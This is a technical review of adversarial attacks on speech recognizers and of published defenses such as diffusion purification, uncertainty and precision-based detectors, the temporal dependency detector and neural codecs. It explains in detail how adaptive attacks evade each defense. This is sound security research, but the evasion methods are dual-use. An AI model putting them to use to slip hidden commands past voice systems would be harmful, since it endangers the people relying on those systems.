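All these attacks were targeted. An untargeted attack would aim directly at raising the 25.4% in the last row, so that figure is not the worst an attacker could do to the transcript. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that training on adaptive attacks protected the recognizer much better than training on attacks made in advance.

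### AudioPure: a thorough test on ten words

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AudioPure, which came before the diffusion purifier of Kühne and colleagues and works in much the same way. AudioPure usually uses three diffusion steps.

Wu and colleagues computed gradients through the diffusion model with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate stages instead of keeping them all in memory. They ran PGD for up to 150 steps, and accuracy stopped falling after about 70. Adding EOT with different numbers of draws barely changed the result. They also tried larger budgets, a black-box attack that queries the system, and a transfer attack from a substitute model trained on the defended system's outputs.

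With perturbations limited to 0.002, about 66 on the 16-bit scale, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy after 100 steps of the white-box attack, down from 97% on clean recordings. Adversarial training kept 71% and the undefended model 1%. Five simple transformations, including downsampling and filtering, also left only 1%. AudioPure kept slightly more accuracy under the black-box attack, 86%, which is expected if the white-box attack's gradients are sound. Because AudioPure used just three diffusion steps, ordinary backpropagation might also have been feasible, and would have been a useful check on the gradients from the adjoint method.

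The AudioPure test covers more of the 2019 checklist than the others in this section, but the defended model only recognizes the spoken digits from zero to nine. Wu and colleagues say AudioPure would also suit full speech recognition, but they don't test it there. Kühne and colleagues later purified recordings of full sentences but reported only a non-adaptive test.

Wu and colleagues also rebuilt Joshi's denoiser for the digit task. Accuracy with the original denoiser was 13% after 10 steps of PGD and 1% after 70. Further training against adaptive attacks raised these figures to 52% and 41%. This agrees with Joshi's results, although the denoiser was a rival to Wu and colleagues' own method and they trained it for only 1,000 steps.

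*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents another detector with an adaptive test. The detector protects software that identifies who is speaking, so its results don't apply to transcription.

### DistriBlock: watching the recognizer's uncertainty

At each output step, a speech recognizer produces a probability distribution over all possible tokens, which may be letters or pieces of words. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) builds detectors from the shape of these distributions. One detector uses entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. The detector averages the entropy over the whole recording and flags the recording if the average is unusual for ordinary speech.

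DistriBlock tested its detector against attacks designed to make its uncertainty measures look normal. It concluded that the detector still caught the resulting examples, or that the examples were so noisy that a second check caught them. The second check compares the transcripts before and after a noise filter, on the same principle as WaveGuard's filtering detector, which failed under adaptive attack. As described, the attacks on DistriBlock targeted only the uncertainty measures, so they did not test the second check against an attacker trying to evade both.

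Two of DistriBlock's three designers later helped to weaken their own result with a new attack. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) used the attack on three German recognizers and reduced DistriBlock's AUC from about 0.96 to between 0.68 and 0.70. The noise was only 4 to 5 dB louder than in an ordinary attack.

### Precision-Varying Prediction

The new defense in that paper uses differences between the formats in which computers store numbers. Near 1, the standard 32-bit format (FP32) can distinguish numbers about 0.0000001 apart, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 have gaps of about 0.001 and 0.008. The same network therefore gives slightly different results in each format. Pizarro and colleagues expected ordinary speech to survive these differences, but they expected adversarial examples to survive less often because they depend on delicate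 adjustments.

The simplest version picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. The detector runs all three and averages the WER between each pair of transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{\text{WER}_{32,16} + \text{WER}_{32,B} + \text{WER}_{16,B}}{3}$$

Here $B$ stands for BF16. A high score means the formats disagree, and the detector flags any recording whose score is unusual for ordinary speech.

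The defense needs no retraining and usually has almost no effect on accuracy. For most of the 18 models that Pizarro and colleagues trained, switching formats changed the WER on clean speech by a few hundredths of a point. The one clear exception was an English model trained in FP16, whose WER on clean speech was 2.9% in FP32 and 5.8% in BF16.

Random formats gave limited protection even against attackers who ignored the defense. In one typical case, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the exact target phrase on all 100 recordings in the format it was made for. The transcript differed from the target for 28% of recordings in FP16 and 83% in BF16. With a random format, the attacker still got the exact phrase about 61% of the time. In BF16, the WER against the attacker's phrase was only 26%, so many of the failed attacks still produced most of the command.

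The detector did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94 on the German recognizers. For English, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 and was lowest for psychoacoustic attacks on a Transformer model.

To attack their own detector, Pizarro and colleagues used the sum of losses that one would try first:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + c \cdot \frac{1}{3} \sum_{p} \ell\big(f_p(x+\delta), \tau\big)$$

where $f_p$ is the recognizer in format $p$, $\tau$ is the target phrase and $\ell$ is the training loss. The detection score itself is not differentiable, because it depends on decoded text. But the attacker doesn't need its gradient. If all three formats output the target, the score is zero, which is as normal as a score can be.

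The attack succeeded every time, with a sentence error rate of 0% measured against the target. The table shows how the attack affected the detectors, including two hybrids that combine the new method with DistriBlock. The first hybrid uses the precision score and the mean entropy, and the second uses the mean entropy in each of the three formats. Ranges cover three German models, each tested on 100 attacked and 100 ordinary recordings.

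| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Segmental ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision score alone | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock alone | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Precision score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy in three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Ordinary attacks on the same models ended at 19.0 to 20.0 dB. The attacker therefore gave up only 1 to 2.4 dB to evade the precision detector, which then did no better than chance.

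Hussain and colleagues had also added losses with equal weights, but their attack was much less successful against mel inversion. The approach probably worked better on the three formats because they run the same network with almost the same numbers. A change that helps the attacker in one format nearly always helps in the others, so the losses rarely conflict.

### The same idea in images

Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan (2020), in *EMPIR*, had already tried mixed precision as an image defense. They trained several networks and chose the label by a vote among them. For CIFAR-10, one network used full precision, and the other two rounded their internal signals to 2 bits (four possible values) and their weights to 4 or 2 bits. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network under all four white-box attacks they tried.

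Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, including EMPIR. They noted that its designers had run standard gradient attacks on the ensemble but had not explicitly analyzed adaptive ones. The team suspected that the coarse rounding masked the gradients, and expected ordinary gradient descent on the whole ensemble to break the defense once the gradients passed through the rounding correctly.

Pizarro's attack has the same basic form. Both defenses depend on different versions of a model giving different outputs for an attacked input, and an attack that fools all the versions together removes that difference. Pizarro and colleagues' attack was easier to carry out because their formats are fine enough for ordinary gradients to work.

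Pizarro and colleagues broke their own detector and published the result, whereas it took outside researchers to break EMPIR. In this respect, speech researchers adopted the image field's standard, but they were slower to use that field's findings. Pizarro and colleagues discuss EMPIR as a predecessor and object to its memory use, but don't mention that attackers had broken it.

### Did 1,000 iterations show convergence?

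Pizarro and colleagues ran their ordinary attacks for 4,000 iterations and their adaptive attacks for 1,000. For the precision detector alone, the shorter run hardly matters, because more iterations could only have made the defense look worse. The adaptive attack had already succeeded on every recording, and its noise was within 2.4 dB of the ordinary attack's.

The case for the hybrids, however, rests on the amount of noise. If an attack stops early, it leaves noise that it could have removed, and that noise is wrongly attributed to the defense. The hybrids also give the attacker more conditions to satisfy, so attacks on them probably need more iterations than the ordinary attack, but they ran for fewer. Each adaptive iteration uses three versions of the network, so 1,000 of them take about as much computing as 3,000 ordinary ones, but they still update the perturbation only 1,000 times.

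Pizarro and colleagues do not plot noise against iterations, so it is unclear whether their attacks had converged after 1,000 iterations. Continuing the same attacks to 4,000 and 10,000 iterations would show whether the noise keeps falling. Another check would be to start from the examples that already beat the precision detector at about 18 dB and then add the entropy condition.

The weights in the loss matter too, and the paper doesn't give the loss it used against the hybrids. DistriBlock uses the mean entropy in one format, and the second hybrid uses it in three. Since the formats behave so similarly, a perturbation that makes one entropy look normal should also bring the other two much closer to normal. Yet the reported noise was 12 to 15 dB louder for the hybrid. Part of the gap may arise because the attack on the hybrid reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while the attack on DistriBlock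 stopped near 0.7. An attack that puts more weight on evasion will end with a lower AUC and more noise, whatever the defense. A fair comparison would measure the noise needed to reach the same AUC against each detector.

### What "only with audible noise" requires

Eisenhofer and colleagues had a good reason to change the claim. An attacker can always substitute a recording of the command, so a defense cannot keep a promise that no input will produce the attacker's phrase. It can more realistically promise that a person would notice.

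However, the new claim is just as easy to get wrong as the old one. The amount of noise in a successful attack is only an upper limit on how much an attacker needs, so a weak attack that succeeds with a lot of noise can make that much noise look necessary when a better attack might need less.

By this standard, Olivier and Raj have the best evidence on targeted attacks, because their attack kept searching for smaller perturbations. Pizarro and colleagues included the size of the perturbation in their loss but stopped after 1,000 iterations. The loss in Dompteur's attack had no term for perturbation size, and the attack's noise varied by almost 20 dB with the learning rate.

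None of these noise figures comes from an attack designed to be hard to hear. Olivier and Raj also tried Qin's psychoacoustic refinement and report that the noise was still clearly audible with their stronger setting, but give no listener ratings. The original attack with hiding failed completely against Dompteur, because Dompteur's filter removes the sounds the attack uses. An attacker could still prefer audible changes that attract little attention, such as noise that resembles breathing or background traffic.

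The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't determine how such changes would sound. A perturbation at 0 dB might be a loud hiss, or it might mostly cancel the original speech and leave a quiet voice giving the command. Pizarro and colleagues say that people could easily hear the attacks on their hybrids. They are very likely right at −0.5 to 3.6 dB, but this is less obvious at 8 to 10 dB in a noisy room, and they ran no listening test.

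Audible noise might warn the owner of a voice assistant, but it won't warn anyone if the room is empty or if software is transcribing thousands of stored calls. Participants in Dompteur's listening test also had the clean original for comparison, which a bystander would not have.

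## Independent re-evaluation: the temporal dependency detector

The temporal dependency detector is the clearest case of a speech defense being tested by outside researchers. Yang, Li and colleagues proposed it in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), before the 2019 guidelines. They ran adaptive attacks on it and concluded that it withstood them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong.

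### How the detector works

The detector transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes only its beginning, usually the first half. It trims the full transcript to the length of the partial one and measures how much they differ:

$$d = \text{CER}\big(f(x_{\text{pre}}),\; f(x)_{1..l}\big), \qquad l = \text{length of } f(x_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $f$ is the recognizer and $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the beginning of recording $x$. The detector flags $x$ if the difference is large. Using WER instead of CER gives similar scores.

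In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half gave "then good bye said the raps", which differs from the start of the full transcript by one letter. After an attack changed the full transcript to "this is an adversarial example", the first half gave "thes on adequate". The attack had only made the complete recording produce the target, so the first half would not necessarily produce the start of it. DeepSpeech also processes a recording in both directions, so removing the second half changes how it transcribes the first.

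Yang and colleagues tested the detector against Carlini and Wagner's attack on 50 recordings from each of two speech collections, Common Voice and LibriSpeech. With WER and the first half of each recording, the detector's AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. The best AUC, 0.969, came from CER and the first four-fifths. A neural network they trained directly to separate attacked recordings from ordinary ones reached only 0.712 and 0.645 on the two collections.

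### The designers' adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues asked whether lessons from images hold for audio, starting with simple input transformations. Downsampling, rounding and median smoothing all weakened Carlini and Wagner's attack. When Yang's team adapted the attack to each transformation, drawing on image research about gradient masking, it succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings. Two and a half years later, Hussain and colleagues wrote that the image guidelines had not been applied to audio. Their summary of Yang's paper covers its adaptive tests of the detector but not those of the transformations.

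The attacks on transformations worked, but their perturbations were loud. Rounding samples to multiples of 256 raised the relative loudness of the perturbation on Common Voice by 26 dB, from about −36 to −9.5 dB. Hussain and colleagues later attacked rounding that was four times as coarse, and the loudness rose by less than 9 dB.

Yang and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector. They perturbed only the first half of each recording, which succeeded 2% of the time. They also attacked the two halves separately and joined the results, which failed. In one case the halves were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the transcript of the joined recording began "this is a quantity of people".

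Their strongest approach, the combination attack, adds a CTC loss for the beginning of the recording to the usual loss for the whole. The attacker has to guess where the detector will cut the recording, and can prepare for several cuts at once. The table gives the detector's AUC, using WER:

| Cuts the attack prepared for | Detector always cuts at 1/2 | Detector cuts at a random point from 0.2 to 0.8 |
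|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random cuts | 0.880 | 0.873 |

The first row shows that an attacker who knows the cut nearly defeats the detector. When the detector used CER instead of WER, its AUC against this attacker was 0.518, close to chance.

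Yang and colleagues put more weight on the random version, but its AUC fell with each cut that the attacker added, from 0.889 to 0.734. These results don't support their description of it as apparently robust in all cases. Their summary gives only the figure for random cuts, about 0.87, but an attacker would choose the five fixed cuts, so 0.734 is the better measure of the detector's strength. The steady decline suggests that a better attack would lower the AUC further.

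### The 2020 attack

Tramèr and colleagues picked this detector for their study of thirteen defenses because it was the only defense outside image classification that they had seen at three leading machine learning conferences. They attacked the random version because it seemed the hardest to break.

They thought the combination attack was almost exactly right. They wrote its loss as

$$\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\,\big(L(f(x'),\,t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\,t_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

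where $x'$ is the attacked recording, $t$ is the target phrase, $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the start of the target, and $L$ is the CTC loss. They had expected a separate weight for each CTC loss. But they were sure that something was wrong for another reason. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on distortion, and the attack still failed on some recordings, which is one of the checklist's signs of a broken attack.

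They suspected the attack program, which lowers its noise limit after each success and is hard to debug. They could not confirm this because Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code.

In their own version, Tramèr and colleagues chose the target for the partial transcript carefully. The detector compares the partial transcript with the full one, but using the start of the current full transcript as the partial target can make the attack's two losses conflict. Suppose the speaker says "turn the lights off" and the attack's target is "open the door". Early in the attack, the full transcript still matches the speaker's words, and the first half of the recording gives "turn the", which has eight characters. The first eight characters of the full transcript are also "turn the", so one loss favors keeping "turn" while the other favors changing it to "open" in the same part of the recording.

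Tramèr and colleagues avoided the conflict by optimizing the partial transcript to match the first eight characters of the target, "open the". Since the full transcript will eventually equal the target, both losses now push the opening words in the same direction.

The length of the partial target also matters. Yang and colleagues' formula probably used a fixed share of the target phrase, which for half of "open the door" would be about "open t". But a perturbation might fit most of the phrase into the first half of the recording, so that this half is transcribed as "open the do". The detector would accept that, since the full transcript starts the same way, but a loss with "open t" as its target would penalize it. Tramèr and colleagues set the target's length to match the current partial transcript, so the attack can place the words anywhere.

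To handle random cuts, they attacked the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time. They lowered the noise limit only when the full transcript matched the target and the partial transcripts matched its beginning exactly. They started with a single weight for both losses and planned to add a second only if needed.

The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector every time. The median distortion on the 16-bit scale was 41 without the detector and 46 with it, a rise of 12%, or about 1 dB. WaveGuard's filtering, which also failed, raised the required distortion by a similar proportion.

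Tramèr and colleagues say that the examples also worked at cuts between the three they attacked, but they give no figures for those cuts and don't say how many recordings they used. These gaps leave some doubt about the exact success rate against random cuts, but hardly any that the detector is insecure.

Hussain and colleagues attribute the success to using several cuts in the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues had prepared for up to five cuts. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that subtle differences in how people implement an attack can decide whether it works. Their paper therefore supports a narrower criticism of speech research than the 2021 claim. Yang and colleagues had thought of the right adaptive attack in 2018, but they accepted its failure as evidence for the defense.

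### Other attacks on the same detector

In 2020, Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, attacked the detector in a different way. They limited the change to each audio sample to a fifth of that sample's own value:

$$|\delta_i| < 0.2\,|x_i|$$

Silent passages therefore stay silent, and the altered waveform keeps the original's shape. They expected this to make the noise harder to hear and to preserve the consistency that the detector checks. Their loss has no term for the detector, so they designed the attack with the defense in mind but did not optimize it against the defense.

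The re-evaluation targeted Wav2letter+, a convolutional recognizer. When the full transcript was "transfer to bob ten dollars", the first half of the audio was transcribed as "transfer to bob", which the detector accepts. When the detector compared transcripts by character error rate (CER), its AUC was 0.51 with the audio cut at 1/2 or 3/4, and 0.70 with the cut at 2/3. There is no obvious reason for the detector to do better at 2/3 than at 1/2 or 3/4, so the difference may be noise from a small test set.

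Zhang and colleagues compare these scores with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but those figures are identical to the ones Yang and colleagues had published for DeepSpeech. Wav2letter+ is a convolutional network and uses only a limited stretch of sound around each moment, so cutting a recording may change its transcripts less than it changes DeepSpeech's. Some of the drop in AUC could therefore come from the recognizer rather than the attack. Running the older attack on Wav2letter+ and reporting the detector's AUC would have shown whether it did.

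Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, built an attack that explicitly controls the property the detector measures. They report that their examples were much harder to detect than those from earlier attacks and had very small perturbations.

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) reports an earlier independent test of the detector, using an attack not designed to evade it. The attack removes some of the frequencies from a word to make phone surveillance software mistranscribe calls. The detector's AUC was 0.527 on 266 attacked and 534 ordinary recordings. The test excluded the one-fifth of attacked recordings for which Google's recognizer returned no text. Both transcripts of such a recording are empty and therefore agree perfectly, so including them would have made the detector's score even worse.

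This attack was untargeted, whereas Yang and colleagues' full-sentence tests of the detector used only targeted attacks. A word garbled near the start of a recording can come out the same way in both transcripts, so the detector, which checks only for disagreement between them, can miss it. The result shows that the detector misses a kind of attack that matters in practice, but it doesn't refute the original claim as directly as Tramèr's attack does.

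### Few outside tests of other speech defenses

Outside researchers seem to have attacked few other speech defenses, and most of those attacks did not target the defense itself. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) tested four existing defenses with adversarial examples made on a varied set of substitute recognizers, without querying the target recognizer. All the attacks succeeded against the temporal dependency detector, whether it used the first 20%, 50% or 80% of the recording.

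The same paper tested MVP-EARS, Zeng and colleagues' detector, which compares several recognizers. The 2024 attack makes each example fool many different recognizers, which the paper gives as the reason for its result. This test filled an important gap in Zeng and colleagues' own evaluation, even though the attack's designers did not optimize it against the detector.

Speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, has had a more systematic review. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested input transformations and adversarial training against adaptive and non-adaptive attacks under the same settings. It found that earlier defenses, tested against only a few non-adaptive attacks, were ineffective against adaptive attacks that used techniques from images. Those techniques need less adjustment for speaker recognition than for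 whole transcripts, because the task is usually to choose a speaker or accept a claimed identity.

Re-evaluation is uncommon for images too. The 2019 guidelines estimated that researchers posted one paper re-testing earlier defenses for every ten proposing defenses. Speech also had far fewer defenses to test. In July 2020, Abdullah and colleagues counted only one mechanism for detecting adversarial audio. This was an undercount, since Rajaratnam and Zeng had each published detectors in 2018, but it shows how little attention work on detection received.

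Where researchers publish probably matters as well. Tramèr and colleagues did not look at security conferences, such as the one that later published *WaveGuard* and *Dompteur*. Anyone attacking a speech defense also needs to know both fields. Tramèr's team included Carlini, who had helped write both the standard speech attack and the image guidelines.

### Comparing new defenses with a broken one

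The temporal dependency detector still serves as a baseline. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues compared their precision-based detector with temporal dependency, noise flooding, and DistriBlock on English recognizers.

Under the 2019 guidelines, if a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced that to 80%, new papers comparing against the defense should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong. For the temporal dependency detector, this means using Tramèr's attack, whose code is public, instead of relying on AUCs above 0.9 against attacks not designed to evade the detector.

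Comparing the two detectors on the same ordinary attacks still shows which one catches those attacks more often, but not which is more secure. The two look much alike under attacks designed for each of them, since both failed with no more than about 2.4 dB of extra noise, although the two teams measured noise differently.

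## Experiments that keep the defense and change the attack

A defense's measured robustness depends partly on the attack used, and testing with only one attack cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the defense. One study of speech recognition and two of speaker recognition each compared different attacks on the same defenses, showing how much of a good result can come from a weak attack. In June 2026, another team tested existing defenses with an attack that drops the usual limit on changes to the waveform.

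### How a neural codec rounds speech

Sadasivan and colleagues found in 2025 that the EnCodec neural codec stopped most attacks that weren't designed to get past it. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan put EnCodec and two similar codecs, DAC and Mimi, in front of a recognizer and attacked each combination in three ways.

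A neural codec starts with an encoder, a network that turns audio into a series of vectors. A quantizer then replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists, and a decoder network turns the result back into sound. The entries are called codewords and the lists codebooks. In residual vector quantization (RVQ), the codec uses several codebooks in turn. It picks the codeword in the first codebook that is nearest to the encoder's output, subtracts it, and uses the next codebook to approximate what is left:

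$$q_k = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_k - e\|_2, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

Here $r_1$ is the encoder's output, $\mathcal{C}_k$ is codebook number $k$, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen codewords $q_k$.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the codewords are single numbers instead of vectors. The first codebook holds 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second holds −0.2, 0 and 0.2. If the encoder outputs 0.73, the nearest first codeword is 0.5, which leaves a remainder of 0.23. The second codeword nearest to that remainder is 0.2, so the decoder receives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If an attacker moves the encoder's output to 0.74, the decoder still receives 0.7. At 0.76, the first codeword changes to 1 and the second to −0.2, so the decoder receives 0.8. Because the decoder's input is constant between such jumps, its gradient with respect to the encoder's output is zero almost everywhere.

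The codec preserves more detail when it uses more codebooks. Increasing the number from two to 32 damages the speech less, but may also preserve a perturbation that two codebooks might have removed.

### Three attacks on the same codecs

The first attack is ordinary PGD on the recognizer alone, with the codec switched on only for the final test. The second, BPDA with EOT, runs the real codec in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. EOT is normally used against random defenses, but these codecs aren't random. Here it smooths out the quantizer's jumps by adding slight noise to eight copies of the recording and averaging over them.

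The third attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the choice of the nearest codeword with a weighted average of all of them:

$$\tilde{Q}(r) = \sum_j w_j e_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r - e_\ell\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

Nearer codewords get more weight, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more. With $\tau = 0.1$, the first codebook in the example turns 0.73 into about 0.722 and 0.74 into about 0.735. A small change in the input changes the output, so the attacker gets a usable gradient. A lower temperature brings the average closer to the codeword the codec picks. At $\tau = 0.01$, 0.73 becomes about 0.56, while the codec picks 0.5. The attack lowers $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final test always uses the real codec.

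Prescott and colleagues ran all three as untargeted attacks with 100 steps and the same step size. They attacked the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings for PGD and 500 of the same recordings for the two slower adaptive attacks. They scaled every recording to a peak amplitude of 1, so a budget of 0.001 keeps the perturbation 60 dB below the peak of the speech.

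The table gives the WER under PGD at that budget, with six codebooks for EnCodec and DAC and 32 for Mimi. Without an attack or a codec, the WER was 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0.

| Processing | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs undid most of the damage. wav2vec 2.0 did worse with MP3 or Opus than with no processing, probably because these codecs distort speech badly at such low bit rates. Under PGD, the neural codecs also seemed to work best with an intermediate number of codebooks. In several cases the WER rose with fewer or more.

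### When the usual adaptive attack is the weak one

At a budget of 0.005, BPDA with EOT raised Whisper's WER to only 7.0% or 7.1% with each of the three codecs. PGD had caused more errors with a fifth of the budget and no knowledge of the codec. The gap of two percentage points might be chance, because the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of recordings, but an attacker with more knowledge and five times the budget should do far better. By the 2019 checklist, this result points to a faulty attack.

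Prescott and colleagues found the fault by tracking the loss each attack was trying to raise. BPDA barely raised this loss, even at large budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised it much more. At a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD also caused substantially more transcription errors than the other two attacks when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. Under SoftVQ-PGD, the best setting mostly disappeared because the WER tended to fall or level off as codebooks were added, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. An engineer who had used PGD to choose the number of codebooks would have tuned the system for an attacker who doesn't know about the codec.

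This matters because a careful researcher would try BPDA with EOT first. Prescott's team varied the number of noisy copies, the amount of noise and the number of steps on 50 recordings, but the overall result didn't change, so routine tuning failed to expose the problem.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate why SoftVQ-PGD did better than BPDA. BPDA replaced the whole codec with the identity function, including the encoder and decoder, which are ordinary networks with usable gradients. SoftVQ-PGD passed gradients through both networks and the softened quantizer, so some of its advantage may come from the encoder and decoder gradients alone. An easy comparison would be to use the identity function only for the quantizer and real gradients everywhere else.

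The paper is clear that SoftVQ-PGD is not the strongest possible attack either. It uses one temperature schedule for every codec, but the effect of a temperature depends on how far apart the codewords are. In the example, $\tau = 0.1$ blurs codewords that are 0.5 apart. If they were 5 apart, the attack would pick the nearest one almost exactly at the same temperature, and the gradient would nearly vanish again. The study gives good reason to distrust the old curve, but it doesn't establish the true relationship between codebooks and errors, because the new one may also depend on the attack.

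The results for wav2vec 2.0 need extra caution. Without any codec, PGD at the largest budget, 0.02, raised its WER to only 34%, compared with 96% for Whisper. Mehlman and colleagues had raised the WER of an undefended DeepSpeech 2 above 100% with the same number of steps and about half the budget. wav2vec 2.0 may be more robust, but the basic attack on it may also be weak, in which case every result for the defended model is too optimistic.

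The paper's conclusions cover only untargeted attacks that cap the change to each sample, one collection of read speech, and the base versions of the two recognizers. The paper leaves targeted attacks for later work.

### Audio compression that BPDA could not break

Older codecs had already caused similar problems in speaker recognition. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested 22 transformations on a system that chooses among ten enrolled speakers. They used 1,000 recordings and untargeted attacks. Most of the transformations failed once the attacks took them into account.

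The exceptions included five kinds of compression with a constant bit rate: Opus, Speex, AMR, and the constant-rate forms of AAC and MP3. Against these, PGD with BPDA did no better than PGD that ignored the compression. Combining BPDA with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed budget, lowered accuracy but required much more noise. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 53 dB to about 33 dB for AAC and 35 dB for MP3.

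Variable-rate compression, which spends more bits on complicated passages, was far easier to break. The same attack with BPDA reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points for AAC and 60 for MP3, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell by at most about 4 dB.

Chen and colleagues point out that in images, BPDA with the identity function had broken all seven input transformations that researchers had attacked with it. Their own results suggest that constant-rate compression is not an effective defense for audio either, even though BPDA did not improve on PGD against it. PGD that ignored the compression had already reduced accuracy to between 0% and 23%, depending on the codec and the number of steps. With constant-rate MP3, accuracy was never above 0.1%.

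The black-box results suggest that the problem is more likely to be the bad gradient obtained with the identity function than a lack of adversarial examples. One of the black-box attacks, FAKEBOB, estimates gradients by sending many noisy copies of a recording to the system. When it queried the system with the compression in place, accuracy fell by a further 53 points for constant-rate AAC and 17 points for constant-rate MP3. Information about the defense therefore helped an attacker who estimated the gradient, but not one who used the identity function as a stand-in.

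Chen's team found a plausible reason by comparing waveforms before and after compression. Constant-rate codecs changed the waveform much more than variable-rate ones, and the researchers think the output of constant-rate codecs no longer lines up with the input in time. Even a half-millisecond delay would invert a 1,000 Hz tone, so approximating the codec with the identity function would give the attack wrong gradients, as it probably did with WaveGuard's mel inversion and LPC.

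The study suggests aligning the two waveforms first or finding a more accurate stand-in, but leaves both for future work. It does not show that a better gradient would break Opus or AMR at low distortion. Still, BPDA's failure is not evidence that either codec is a strong defense.

### One vocoder, two gradients

Attacking the same defense with its exact gradient is the best way to find out whether a stand-in gradient is misleading. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) did this in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* for two of four defenses, using 1,283 test recordings and a system that tells 40 speakers apart.

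One of the four defenses, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the recording. DefenseGAN searches the spectrograms that a generative network can produce for the one closest to the input. A variational autoencoder (VAE) passes the spectrogram through a narrow bottleneck to remove small perturbations. The last defense uses a vocoder to rebuild the waveform from a mel spectrogram, much as WaveGuard's mel inversion does.

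DefenseGAN's search has no usable gradient, so the team attacked it only with BPDA. The VAE and the vocoder are differentiable networks, so the team could attack each with BPDA and then with exact gradients. The table gives the accuracy under a many-step attack that works like PGD.

| Defense | Gradient | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DefenseGAN | BPDA | 23.6% | 2.8% |
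| VAE | BPDA | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| VAE | Exact | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Vocoder | Exact | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Smoothing | Exact | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | BPDA | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | Exact | 93.3% | 86.7% |

At a budget of 0.01, the vocoder's accuracy was 99.5% with one gradient and 0.8% with the other. Nothing about the defense had changed.

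More computation would not have revealed this. With BPDA, 100 steps and ten random restarts, the vocoder kept 99.5% accuracy. More steps help an attack that is moving in roughly the right direction, but the BPDA gradient was apparently of little use. Other items on the 2019 checklist would have caught the problem. At a budget of 0.2, about 6,550 on the 16-bit scale, a one-step BPDA attack left 77% accuracy and the many-step version left 92%. A many-step attack should not do worse than a one-step attack, and with so much noise allowed, accuracy should have been close to the 2.5% expected from guessing.

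Joshi and colleagues present BPDA as the right attack for someone who doesn't know the vocoder's parameters. That is a legitimate threat model, but such an attacker could do better than the identity function by downloading a public vocoder, or training one, and using its gradients. The team doesn't report trying this.

The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy of 93% across the attacks for smoothing combined with the vocoder, which matches the BPDA results. With exact gradients, the same twelve attack settings average 76%, and the lowest result is 3%. Even 76% overstates the defense's robustness, because an attacker would pick the strongest attack available, and the average includes an attack transferred from another model that left the undefended system at 100% accuracy.

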